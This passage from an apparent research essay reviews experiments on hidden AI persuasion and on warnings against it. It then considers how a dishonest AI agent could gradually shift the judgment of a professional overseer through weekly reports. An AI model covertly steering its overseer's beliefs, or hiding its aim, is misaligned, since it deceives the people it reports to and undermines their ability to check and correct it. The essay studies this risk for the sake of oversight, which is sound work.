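People resist hidden persuasion much better when they are told the persuader's tactics and aim. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Without help, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards that aim. When the screen showed the chatbot's tactics and aim during the conversation, their beliefs moved 3.3 points.

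But the labels came from the chatbot's own plan, which the researchers could read. When two of them tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. The experiment shows how useful it would be to know an agent's aim, but an overseer can't count on a dishonest agent to write it down.

General warnings have reduced AI persuasion by varying amounts. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that a chatbot can have instructions to persuade and may select what it presents, which cut the change in their beliefs by about half. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect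 by 28%.

Warnings failed with writing assistants. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* quotes Williams-Ceci as surprised that explaining the bias, before or after the task, did not reduce the shift. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), telling writers that AI might make their opinions look more extreme didn't reliably make them edit the AI's text more. In the e-book experiment, the share of people choosing promoted books was 6 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference could have been due to chance.

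A possible reason is that a warning helps when there is an opponent to argue with. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who received the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more. It is harder to argue with a suggested phrase, or with a flat description of a book you haven't read.

Warnings can also make people less likely to accept a correction, as happened in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where ChatGPT was correcting mistaken beliefs about economics.

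### From the public to a professional overseer

None of these experiments studied a professional who spends months judging an AI's technical work. Such a person differs from the participants in several ways, and the most important difference favours the AI.

Velez and colleagues' chatbot had little effect partly because people rarely raised the subject. This was the main obstacle to hidden influence on voters, and it hardly exists for the overseer, whose job is to ask the agent about the alloy every day. Nearly all her conversations give the agent a chance to influence her, compared with 3.4% in the experiment. We can't infer that the effect on her would be 30 times as large, because users who had more than twice as many persuasive conversations were no more persuaded than others.

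Repeated exposure probably favours the AI too. The effects of a single conversation fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, about 40% of the effect remained after a month, and in their 2026 study, an effect of 12.9 points shrank to 1.9 after five to ten months. An overseer who gets a new report every week has less time to recover. Suppose each report moves her by one point and 40% of that shift remains four weeks later. If the shifts add up and fade steadily, she eventually ends up about five points from where she would otherwise have been. Velez and colleagues saw no build-up in their weekly surveys, though their chatbot said very little each week.

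The metallurgist's expertise helps her, but perhaps less than she would expect. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Those participants were members of the public, and she knows alloys much better than they knew the issues. But an agent that knows more than she does could still tell her things she has no way to judge.

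It is less clear whether the technical subject helps the overseer or the agent. She can check a claim about an alloy by repeating a measurement, whereas nobody can measure whether basic income is a good idea. But she has no party loyalty to make her resist changing her opinion of an alloy, and she expects the agent's reports to change it, since that is their purpose.

A biased AI can also shift judgments that aren't political. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people looked at sets of 12 faces and judged whether they were more sad or more happy. After each answer, they saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They switched about a third of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs. Working with the AI also made their own judgments more biased, even though they always answered first.

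An overseer has more time and authority than the participants, whose conversations with debaters and AI typically lasted 14 minutes and gave them no chance to check anything. She can take a day, look up the claims that matter and ask a colleague. She can also require short reports with few claims, which would remove much of what made the AI persuasive.

Velez and colleagues point out that companies have a commercial reason not to slant their chatbots, because users who notice may leave. But an overseer who finds her agent a little pushy will usually have to keep working with it.
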